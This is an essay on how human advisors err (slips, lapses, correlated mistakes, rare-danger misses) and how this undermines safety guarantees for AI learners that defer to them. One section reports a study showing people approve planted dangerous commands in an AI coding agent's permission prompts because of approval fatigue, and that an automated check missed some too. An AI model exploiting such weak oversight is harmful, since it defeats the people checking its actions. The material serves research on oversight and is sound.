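Slips would also corrupt the check for unfamiliar situations. The learner copies the advisor's answer whenever it asks about something new, so it copies slips too. If it survives one, it stores the wrong action as evidence that the action is acceptable in similar situations. If a slip has a 10% chance of killing someone, the advisor takes that risk once, but the learner could take about the same risk again every time a wrong prediction agrees with the stored answer.

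Both problems look repairable if the slips are independent and the right answer is always the most common one. Angluin and Laird's learner can find the true rule despite random errors, given enough examples. In the 2025 model, the advisor only reports its answers, so the learner could ask several times before copying or storing one. Repeated queries would be pointless in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm as it stands, because a deterministic advisor would give the same answer every time. A repaired proof would therefore need an assumption about how the advisor errs, which an advisor-relative guarantee was supposed to avoid.

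### Failing together with the advisor

An advisor with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error per step has only a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. By the 2024 definition, a learner that walks into a trap on its first step has a regret of only 0.000045, because it lost only that small chance of survival. The 2025 paper rules out such a learner by comparing the logarithms of the learner's and advisor's chances of survival. But a learner with three quarters of the advisor's chance would have a regret of only about 0.3, and would survive only about 3 of every 100,000 runs. The guarantees for the conservative imitator and the pessimistic planner also do not prevent a catastrophe that the advisor would probably cause.

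Plaut and colleagues accept that their guarantee becomes trivial in this case. They think anyone using AI where the stakes are high should make sure the advisor is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if no such advisor exists. They also point out that their bounds limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe, which is useful if the advisor is reliable for a while.

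"Almost always safe" is a demanding condition over a long run. To keep the chance of a fatal error over 10,000 steps to 1%, the advisor's fatal error rate must be about one in a million per step. The designer no longer needs to know how errors vary with the stakes or which situations cause them, but still needs evidence about how often the rarest and most serious errors occur.

The comparison is also per step, and a learner may act much faster than a person. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error per decision, who makes 100 decisions a day for 250 days a year, has about a 2.5% chance of making a fatal error in a year. A learner that is equally safe per decision but makes a million decisions a day has about a 63% chance of making one on the first day.

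## Do people err less when the stakes are higher?

Suppose an advisor picks the worse of two options 10% of the time, and the loss from that error then grows tenfold. An epsilon-greedy advisor still errs 10% of the time. A Boltzmann advisor's odds of erring fall from 1/9 to (1/9)^10, or about one in 3.5 billion. In van Damme and Weibull's example, where the chance of an error is roughly inversely proportional to the loss it causes, the error rate falls to 1.1%.

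An experimenter can raise the stakes by multiplying every payoff, or by making one error worse and leaving the other payoffs unchanged. An advisor who weighs each loss as a share of everything at stake should respond only to the second change. Kosoy's 2017 theorem does not cover such an advisor, so experiments that multiply every payoff give direct evidence about whether the theorem applies to people.

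### Paying people to be right

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Each student answered two questions for no bonus and then two of a different type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings ($1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

Some questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and students had to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10, but the answer is 5. Other questions asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer when only 1% of the women screened have it. In a third type, students had to pick which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. An abstract version used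 numbers and colours, and a familiar one was about catching under-age drinkers in a bar.

| Task | Correct, no bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, familiar | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card selection, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card selection, familiar | 53% | 59% | 62% |

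Students spent 39% longer on their answers when offered the large bonus than when offered the small one, so they were evidently trying harder. But only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The large bonus did not reduce anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on an irrelevant number.

We can compare this with the Boltzmann formula in the familiar card problem. There are 16 ways to choose from four cards, and only one is right. If B is the bonus, the formula gives

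p(right) = e^(βB) / (e^(βB) + 15).

A success rate of 59% with the small bonus implies βB ≈ 3.07. With a bonus 100 times as large, βB would be 307 and the error rate would be about 10⁻¹³², but the error rate in the experiment was 38%.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because students also like being right and solved the problem 53% of the time for nothing. If we credit the small bonus only with the rise from 53% to 59%, the predicted error rate for the large one is still about one in 20 billion. Even if the large bonus felt only ten times as valuable as the small one, the prediction would be 8%. (The difference between 53% and 59% could itself be chance, in which case money had no measurable effect to extrapolate from.)

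Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people override a first impression, but not find the right way of looking at a harder problem. Within each bonus level, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The result surprised specialists. On average, 68 researchers and students trained in the field had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

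Earlier research had similar results, although it mostly used smaller sums. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments and found that incentives most often had no effect on average performance. Higher pay often helped in judgement tasks where effort matters, and it usually made results less variable. But no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality through incentives alone.

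### Multiplying the payoffs in a game

Quantal response equilibrium, the theory McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, predicts more precisely how stakes affect errors. In its exponential version, multiplying every payoff in a game by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so players should make fewer errors and move closer to the Nash equilibrium, which the larger payoffs leave unchanged.

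For example, suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 9 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. The second wins 1 if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads half the time, since otherwise the second could exploit the pattern. With β = 1, quantal response theory predicts heads 89% of the time, because the chance of winning 9 draws the first player to heads and players respond too weakly to small differences in payoff. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the prediction falls to 61%.

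McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested predictions of this kind in simple two-player games. Their data gave little support to the predicted effect of payoff size, and the theory fitted significantly better when they allowed players to differ from one another. The negative result is more persuasive because two of the three researchers had created the theory.

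The finding is consistent with a Boltzmann model in which players judge each payoff relative to the others in the game, since they would behave the same way after a tenfold increase in stakes. But Kosoy's bound fails for that kind of advisor. Enke and colleagues also cite several experiments in which higher stakes did bring play closer to equilibrium, so the evidence from games is mixed.

### Blunders in chess

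Chess players make decisions they can't take back, in a game they have practised for years and badly want to win. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces, so researchers can identify errors in these endgames with certainty. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, defined a blunder as a move that turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. They studied 24.6 million decisions by amateurs online and 880,000 by top tournament players.

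The best predictor of a blunder was the share of available moves that were blunders. If this share is d, a simple formula roughly reproduces the blunder rate:

d / (c − (c − 1)d).

In this model, a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players.

| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Top players blunder |
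|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

In all of these positions, a blunder loses between half a point and a full point, yet the amateurs' blunder rate varies by a factor of about 50. The situation can also matter more than skill. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps experience had taught the stronger players a rule of thumb that fails in those positions.

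Salant and Spenkuch (2024) extended this kind of analysis in *Complexity and Satisficing* to about 227 million endgame choices by nearly a quarter of a million experienced players. They measured a move's complexity partly by how many further moves were needed to force checkmate. Players were less likely to choose a winning move when it was more complex, and more likely to choose a losing move when it was more complex. The Boltzmann formula assigns equal probability to moves of equal value, so complexity should make no difference between them. A separate experiment with almost 4,000 players confirmed that they judged complex moves less accurately.

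Their data fit a player who examines moves one at a time and takes the first that seems good enough. The data also conflict with the idea that players compare all the moves they consider and pick the one that looks best. An advisor who accepts the first plan that seems good enough could approve a fatal plan without considering a safer one.

Some chess evidence supports the idea behind the Boltzmann model, that people take more care when more is at stake. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games. They used a chess program to measure how much a deep search improves on a shallow one in each position. Players thought for longer where the improvement was greater, and stronger players did so more consistently. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, found that skilled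 players weighed the benefit of thinking about a move against having less time later. Weaker players spent too long on moves when their time was short. Matching care to the stakes therefore seems to be partly a skill, and an advisor may lack it in an unfamiliar job.

Professional chess players also appear to relax once they are ahead. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) found that they departed from a chess program's preferred move about 7 percentage points more often when ahead by more than half a pawn than when the position was roughly level. But a player who is well ahead may have several winning moves, so a departure isn't necessarily an error.

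*A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (Regan, 2016) gives another reason to be cautious about errors identified only by a program. Elite players seemed to make six times as many large errors when they were very slightly behind as when they were very slightly ahead, although the stakes are almost the same. Regan suspects that this difference is an artefact of how programs evaluate drawn positions. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by using only solved endgames.

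**Extra care has limits.** Higher stakes reduce errors mainly by making people take more care, so the effect of extra time roughly indicates how much higher stakes could help. In the three-minute chess games that Anderson and colleagues studied, the blunder rate rose sharply as the clock ran out, but it was nearly constant when players had more than about ten seconds left. In Howard's data, players lost an average of 1.75 pawns' worth of advantage per move in 15-second games and 0.87 in 15-minute games. The average loss was only halved with a time limit 60 times as long, though different people may prefer different time limits.

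In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) separated the effect of the clock from the difficulty of the position. They trained a program to imitate human moves, using the clock as one of its inputs. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the program 11.4%. When the researchers changed only the timing inputs to those of a player with plenty of time, the program blundered 9.0% of the time. By this estimate, time pressure accounted for about a fifth of these players' blunders, and the rest would have happened even with plenty of time.

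### Operators, drivers and their equipment

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and railways need error rates for people who know that a mistake could kill someone. Two widely used methods, THERP and HEART, start with a typical error probability for a task and adjust it for the conditions. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. J. C. Williams developed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, a few years later.

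One of HEART's categories comes close to an ideal advisor. In it, a highly trained and motivated person performs a familiar, well-designed routine task, fully aware of what failure would mean and with time to correct mistakes, but without significant aids such as checklists. HEART's error probability for this category is 0.0004, or one in 2,500, compared with 0.02 for a quick routine task involving little skill.

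HEART then multiplies these probabilities by up to 17 if the situation is unfamiliar and important, by up to 11 if time is short, and by up to 8 if there is no obvious way to reverse an unintended action. Low morale multiplies them by at most 1.2, so conditions matter far more than motivation in this method. In THERP, moderately high stress doubles the probability that an experienced operator makes an error when following a step-by-step procedure, and extreme stress multiplies it by five. If higher stakes frighten the advisor, errors could become more common, which neither the Boltzmann nor the epsilon-greedy model allows.

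These figures rest partly on expert judgement, and nobody derived them by varying the stakes while holding everything else fixed. They are evidence that experienced engineers expect careful people to make errors at a rate well above zero.

Accident statistics can make people look much more reliable than this, because they also reflect the equipment. Many British railway signals have a system that automatically brakes a train if it passes them at red. Suppose a driver mistakenly passes one red signal in 50,000, and the brakes prevent a dangerous outcome 95% of the time. A dangerous outcome then occurs once in a million red signals. A designer who used that figure for the driver alone would underestimate the driver's error rate by a factor of 20. If a learner delegated to the same driver on a line without automatic brakes, it would face a risk of one in 50,000.

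Checklists have the same effect on the statistics, as do interlocks, which physically block an action until it is safe. HEART's lowest error probability, 0.00002, applies to someone responding to a command, helped by an automated system that correctly interprets what is happening. This is a twentieth of the figure for the ideal worker without aids, but the tasks differ, so the equipment doesn't account for all of the reduction.

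### A Boltzmann term with a floor

The evidence fits neither model alone. People who settle for a first impression, or stop concentrating once a game is nearly won, can do better by taking more care. Those who misunderstand a problem gain little from working harder on it, and a practised operator can still press the wrong button. A simple compromise is to add a floor to the Boltzmann formula, much as Christiano and colleagues did for their raters:

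p(error) = f + (1 − f) × (Boltzmann error rate),

where the floor f depends on the task but not on the stakes.

Enke and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the floor's share of errors. If a hundredfold increase in the bonus removed the whole Boltzmann term, the remaining errors were the floor. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the error rate fell from 62% to 52%, so the floor made up more than four fifths of the errors at the small bonus. In the familiar card problem, the rate fell from 41% to 38%, so the floor made up over nine tenths. The floor differs greatly between tasks, as it does between chess positions, so a designer can't assume that a floor measured in one job holds in another.

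For a practised physical action the floor may be far below the 3% slip rate used earlier, but it can still dominate the fatal risk. If the Boltzmann advisor in the three-action example (β = 0.1) slips into a random action at a rate s, the chance of a fatal error is

p(fatal) = s/3 + (1 − s) × (Boltzmann rate).

The Boltzmann rate is 0.0024% when the fatal action carries a loss of 100, so slips contribute more than the Boltzmann term if the advisor slips more than about once in 14,000 delegations. The table uses the three HEART probabilities as slip rates. Its last column covers 10,000 delegations, roughly the number Kosoy's 2017 learner needs in a million steps.

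| Slip rate | Fatal, cost 100 | Fatal, cost 1,000 | Risk in 10,000 delegations, cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0024% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost 0 |
| 0.002% | 0.0030% | 0.0007% | 6% |
| 0.04% | 0.016% | 0.013% | 74% |
| 2% | 0.67% | 0.67% | almost 100% |

At a slip rate of 0.04%, a tenfold increase in the loss from the fatal action makes that action only 15% less likely. The expected loss from fatal errors therefore rises more than eightfold. Without slips, the same increase would make a fatal error practically impossible.

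An error floor caused by misunderstanding is more dangerous than these averages suggest, because the errors cluster in particular situations. Offering a larger reward for the right answer is unlikely to help.

The table's assumption that a third of all slips are fatal is also pessimistic. HEART's probabilities cover every way of getting a task wrong, and most of those may be harmless. Designers can reduce the fatal share without changing the person. If they moved the dangerous switch so that only one slip in 300 hit it, the 74% risk would fall to 1.3%.

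## Are errors independent and stable over time?

Two advisors can both have a slip rate of 0.04%, even if one makes an error about once every 2,500 tasks throughout a career and the other makes 40 errors in 100,000 tasks, all on one afternoon. A learner that asks each question several times before acting is fairly safe with the first advisor, but the second may give it the same wrong answer every time that afternoon. Most of the learning proofs also assume a fixed advisor, whose chance of error may depend on the situation but not on how tired the advisor is or how long it has been since the last question.

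### Lapses come in runs

Psychologists use the word lapses for the errors that people and animals sometimes make even on easy tasks. The classic model treats each lapse as a separate toss of a biased coin, much as the epsilon-greedy model does. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) compared the classic model with one in which the subject switches between hidden states, each with its own way of choosing. The switching model predicted choices better for all 37 mice in their main dataset, which came from a visual task with two possible answers.

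One mouse was right 80% of the time overall. It spent 69% of its trials in an engaged state, where it was right 90% of the time, and the rest in two biased states, one favouring the left and the other the right, where it was right about 60% of the time. Across all the mice, the median stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in the biased ones. If lapses occurred independently on 20% of trials, a run of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average.

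Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently. The switching model fitted 24 of them better than the lapse model did, with a median of six switches per session. Most people stayed fairly engaged throughout and alternated between leaning towards one answer and leaning towards the other, rather than between paying attention and drifting off. The improvement in fit was modest, since 500 trials were only about 90 times more likely under the switching model than under the lapse model.

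The duration of such states is uncertain. In *Sharing the spotlight*, Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) gave mice, monkeys and 11 people the same virtual-reality task and sorted the trials into four states by speed and accuracy. The average state lasted between six and seven trials, but the researchers had smoothed the data over five trials, and the durations increased in proportion to the smoothing. Switches between fast and slow states were almost unrelated to the task's difficulty, so a learner probably can't predict from the task when its advisor's attention will change.

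Repeating a question helps less when errors come in runs. Suppose a person leans towards the wrong answer half the time, and errs 60% of the time then but only 4% of the time otherwise. A single answer is wrong 32% of the time. If the learner asks 15 times in a row, all the answers come from the same state, and the majority is wrong 39% of the time, which is worse than asking once. If the learner spaces the questions far enough apart that the person's state is independent each time, the majority is wrong only 7% of the time. Spacing is therefore a simple remedy for a bias that comes and goes, provided the decision can wait.

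### Errors in the reasoning itself

Spacing doesn't help with an error that a person makes every time. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured how much human error is of this kind. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns in quick succession and judged which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each pattern was weak evidence, so the best method was to add the evidence up. In two experiments, 89% and 96% of the variability around the ideal choices came from how people weighed and combined the evidence, and little came from poor eyesight or careless responses. *Noise in Cognition* (2025), a review, calls this computational noise.

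A third experiment showed every sequence twice without telling the participants. A fixed bias would produce the same answer both times, while random noise often wouldn't. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about a third of the departure from ideal choices to repeatable biases and two thirds to unstructured noise. If a learner could average a person's internal estimates over 15 repetitions, the squared error would fall to about

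33% + 67%/15 ≈ 37%

of its original size. More repetitions would bring it closer to 33%, but never below.

The mix of random and deterministic noise differs between tasks. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) used repeated games in the same way and found that deterministic noise accounted for only about 14% of the variability in people's behaviour. The amount of noise can change too. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023), people chose more variably but learned more precisely in one experimental condition than in the other two. An advisor's error rate measured under one set of conditions may therefore be wrong for another.

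Noise can also spread from one answer to the next. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart point out in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* that imprecise inference can cause unwarranted changes in behaviour. Participants in their task were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 87.0% for optimal inference. If each judgement builds on the last, one miscalculation may make several later answers wrong, and a learner that treats those answers as independent will overestimate how much evidence it has.

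Some of the repeatable biases in the card task were familiar. People gave too much weight to the most recent patterns and to nearly vertical or horizontal ones. A second person would probably have the same biases, so a learner can't assume that asking someone else will remove them.

### Separate people, the same mistakes

Software engineers tested the assumption that errors are independent in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the outputs. This protects against mistakes only if the programs rarely fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but across a million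 tests, two or more versions failed together substantially more often than Knight and Leveson expected.

People who never communicate can still fail together because some situations are harder than others. Let p(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen person errs in situation x. Two people who work separately both err with probability

average of p(x)² = (average of p(x))² + variance of p(x).

The variance is zero only if every situation is equally hard. If everyone errs 1% of the time in every situation, two people err together 0.01% of the time. If everyone errs half the time in 2% of situations and never elsewhere, the average error rate is still 1%, but two people err together 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. A majority of three such people is wrong 1% of the time, the same as one person alone.

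The chess results in the previous section allow a rough estimate of how much real variation in difficulty makes errors coincide. If positions with the three amateur blunder rates given there (0.7%, 6% and 38%) were equally common, two amateurs facing the same position would both blunder 4.9% of the time, compared with 2.2% if their errors were independent. The true figure may be higher, because positions with the same share of bad moves can also differ in difficulty.

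Knight and Leveson studied programmers, not advisors, but advisors trained from the same manual may share mistakes for similar reasons. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of making inaccurate statements and stressed that the experiment had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. When failures are correlated, a majority vote can still be more reliable than a single program, but multiplying the individual error rates overstates the benefit.

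Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that software versions fail independently at very high levels of reliability, and that other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models make extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes.

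### Rare dangers are easier to miss

An advisor's error rate also depends on how often danger has appeared before. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to this effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

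*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rarer didn't reliably reduce people's ability to tell them from distractors, but it made people demand much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, perhaps because nearly all that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. The 1.8 figure may be too high, since less precise studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

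Demanding more evidence is sensible for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. In signal detection theory, a harmless case produces evidence that varies around 0 and a dangerous one produces evidence that varies around d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person reports danger when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If a share π of cases is dangerous and a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is

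d/2 + ln((1 − π)/(πR))/d.

With d = 2.5, R = 1 and half the cases dangerous, the best threshold is 1.25 and the person misses 11% of dangers. If only 1% of cases are dangerous, the best threshold rises to 3.09 and the person misses 72%. If a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 1.25 and the miss rate to 11%. A designer therefore needs an advisor who gives enough weight to rare disasters. Misses have few consequences in most laboratory experiments, so these may exaggerate how often people miss rare dangers, though professionals are also prone to such misses in their own fields.

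The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. They conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. They measured mind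 wandering but did not manipulate it, so it may not be the cause. If it is, people miss rare dangers partly because of runs of inattention, and an advisor who gives two answers close together could easily miss the same danger both times.

These results are relevant to proofs in which the learner asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. The experiments varied how often a search contained a target, not how often someone asked for a search, so they do not show that the advisor gets worse as the learner gets better. A learner that asks only about doubtful actions may show its advisor a higher share of dangerous ones than a learner that asks about everything.

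Even if rare requests made the advisor less reliable, fewer requests could still be safer. In an earlier example, a learner that delegated 32 times in a million steps had a 97% chance of surviving if the advisor made one fatal slip per 1,000 delegations. If the slip rate were four times as high, the learner's chance would drop to 88%, still far higher than if it delegated 10,000 times to the more reliable advisor.

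### Approving an AI agent's actions

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, which makes their users advisors in an everyday sense. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% isn't an error rate, since most commands are probably harmless. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

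Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 83% missed it when it appeared early in a session, and about 95% missed it after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes alone don't explain why testers did worse later in a session, since the stakes were low from the start.

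Majority voting would let more dangerous commands through than a single reviewer would. If three people independently miss a dangerous command 86% of the time, a majority of them will approve it 95% of the time. Blocking a command when any one of them refuses would reduce that to 65%, but would cause more false alarms.

The study also allows a test of whether a person's errors are independent of a program's. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers refused 137 of the commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of those it missed (5%). Both therefore missed 110, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. Requiring both to approve would have cut the number of missed commands from 116, with the check alone, to 110. Six refusals is a small number, but the pattern resembles Knight and Leveson's result,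 with the second reviewer least useful where the first one failed.

### When one cause misleads every answer

A wrongly labelled switch can mislead everyone who relies on it, however many times the learner asks. Let c be the share of occasions on which such a common cause makes every answer wrong. On all other occasions the errors are independent, and the majority of k answers is wrong with probability m(k). The overall chance of a wrong decision is

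c + (1 − c) × m(k).

As k grows, m(k) shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. The table assumes that c is 1% and that each answer is otherwise wrong 10% of the time.

| Answers per decision | Wrong, independent errors only | Wrong, with the common cause | Risk of a wrong decision in 100, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.27% | 72% |
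| 15 | 0.003% | 1.003% | 63.5% |
| 23 | 0.00005% | 1.00005% | 63.4% |

Without the common cause, 23 answers would reduce the risk over 100 decisions to about 0.005%. With it, the learner gains almost nothing after about the first dozen answers. To reduce the error rate to one in a million, the designer has to make common causes at least that rare. Varying the people, times and sources of information can help, but each change removes only the causes that the answers no longer share.

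Confirmation steps have the same weakness. If the person in the earlier example, who slips once in 1,000 times, repeats one in ten of those slips when asked to confirm, both answers are wrong once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million. The chance of this happening at least once in 10,000 actions then rises from 1% to 63%.

### Which guarantees survive

Correlated errors are less of a problem for delegation than for voting on reported advice. Adding up the chance of a fatal error in each delegation gives an upper bound on the total risk, whether or not the errors are independent. Correlation can even reduce the risk. With independent errors, a 1% fatal error rate gives a 63% risk over 100 delegations. Suppose instead that each day has an independent 10% chance of being bad, and that the advisor's fatal error rate is 10% on bad days and zero on others. The average rate is still 1%, but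 the risk from 100 delegations on a single day is only 10%. If the learner spreads them evenly over ten days, the risk rises to 49%. Spacing out requests can therefore harm a learner that delegates, although it helps one that votes on reported advice.

Kosoy's condition requires a sane advisor to have zero chance of a fatal error and to take a good action with probability above ε. If the advisor's attention varies, both requirements must hold in every state of attention. The second is more fragile, because an advisor may sometimes only idle for long stretches, and the learner may then have to delegate many more times than Kosoy's theorem allows.

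For a Boltzmann advisor, the expected losses from separate delegations can still be added together, as long as the Boltzmann formula holds on each occasion regardless of what happened before. Correlated errors do weaken the learner's inferences. If errors are independent, a learner that sees the epsilon-greedy advisor take the same action twice can infer that the chance of another action being the good one is about 0.02%. If the advisor always repeats a slip, the second observation adds no information, and the chance stays at 2%. Voting and confirmation steps, the main protection against an epsilon-greedy advisor, cannot reduce the error rate below the common-cause rate c.

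Even when errors are correlated, a ceiling on a boundedly suboptimal advisor's expected loss over a whole run still holds, because expected losses add up with or without independence. A quantilizer's guarantee also holds if its limit applies to complete courses of action. Adversarial models don't assume independence, so their results hold as long as the limit on errors does. But a limit of five wrong answers in total is hard to believe for an advisor whose attention can lapse for a dozen questions in a row.

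Among the advisor-relative guarantees, those of Plaut and colleagues require the advisor to give the same answer every time a situation recurs, which rules out an advisor whose state changes. Cohen and colleagues' imitator can handle runs of errors if its list of policies includes one that depends on past events in the right way.

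## What follows when the error model is wrong, and can it be checked?

Real people slip, misunderstand problems and lose concentration, so none of the five noise models describes them exactly. A learner that assumes one of them will draw some wrong conclusions from its advisor's behaviour. Researchers call this mismatch between model and person misspecification, and most of the theory about it concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

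### Mismatches that do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which mismatches are harmless. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the learner's noise model were right. A mismatch is harmless by their weaker standard if this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and by their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

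A learner that assumes a Boltzmann advisor meets the weaker standard if the real advisor takes every action with some positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. The epsilon-greedy advisor meets both conditions if it chooses evenly among equally good actions. To meet the stricter standard, the learner can be wrong only about β, and the real advisor must be a Boltzmann advisor.

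The three-action example shows the difference. The epsilon-greedy advisor takes the good action 98 times as often as either of the others. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann advisor with β = 0.1 puts the loss from each of the other actions at

ln(98)/0.1 ≈ 46.

The learner correctly concludes that the good action is best, but it estimates a loss of 46 for both idling and the fatal action, when the true losses are 1 and 100. If it had to choose between idling and an even chance of the good or the fatal action, it would gamble, because it estimates an expected loss of only 23 from gambling. The true expected loss is 50 from gambling and 1 from idling.

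A sane advisor can mislead this learner completely. If the advisor idles 94% of the time and takes the good action 6% of the time, the learner infers that idling is the goal and idles forever. Kosoy's learner handles the same advisor because it assumes only that the advisor is sane.

A wrong value of β is harmless only for learning what the advisor wants. If the learner assumes β = 0.1 and the true value is 0.05, it underestimates every loss by the same factor, so its ranking stays correct. But the advisor's chance of a fatal error is 0.34%, not the 0.0024% implied by the assumed β. A learner that relied on the assumed β to decide when to delegate would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 140.

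Assuming a perfect advisor is the most fragile choice, because Skalse and Abate find that this model tolerates no misspecification at all.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

Kosoy's formula shrinks a reward by a factor γ, called the discount rate, for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner can't be sure of finding the right optimal policies if it has the wrong γ or is wrong about how the person's actions change the environment. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that a nearly correct value may not give a nearly correct result, although in 2023 they had presumed that it would.

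Suppose a person with γ = 0.99 can pay a cost X now for a benefit Y one step later, and the person's choices show that the deal is worth 1 to them overall. The learner can work out this net value from behaviour but can't observe X or Y. If it assumes γ = 0.991, it might settle on X = 10,000 and Y = 10,091.8, because

0.991 × 10,091.8 − 10,000 ≈ 1.

With those figures, the deal is worth about −9 at the person's real discount rate, so an error of 0.001 in γ makes a bad deal look good.

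Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can put the learned reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. A small error about the environment can do the same. Both results cover perfect, Boltzmann and many other advisors. These results matter in practice because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

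The example depends on the learner considering very large costs and benefits that almost cancel. If it knew that X was at most 100, its worst error would be to value the deal at about 0.9 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function then has to be among those that remain. Villin and colleagues impose such a limit by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights. If the learner has the wrong β, their bound grows only in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.

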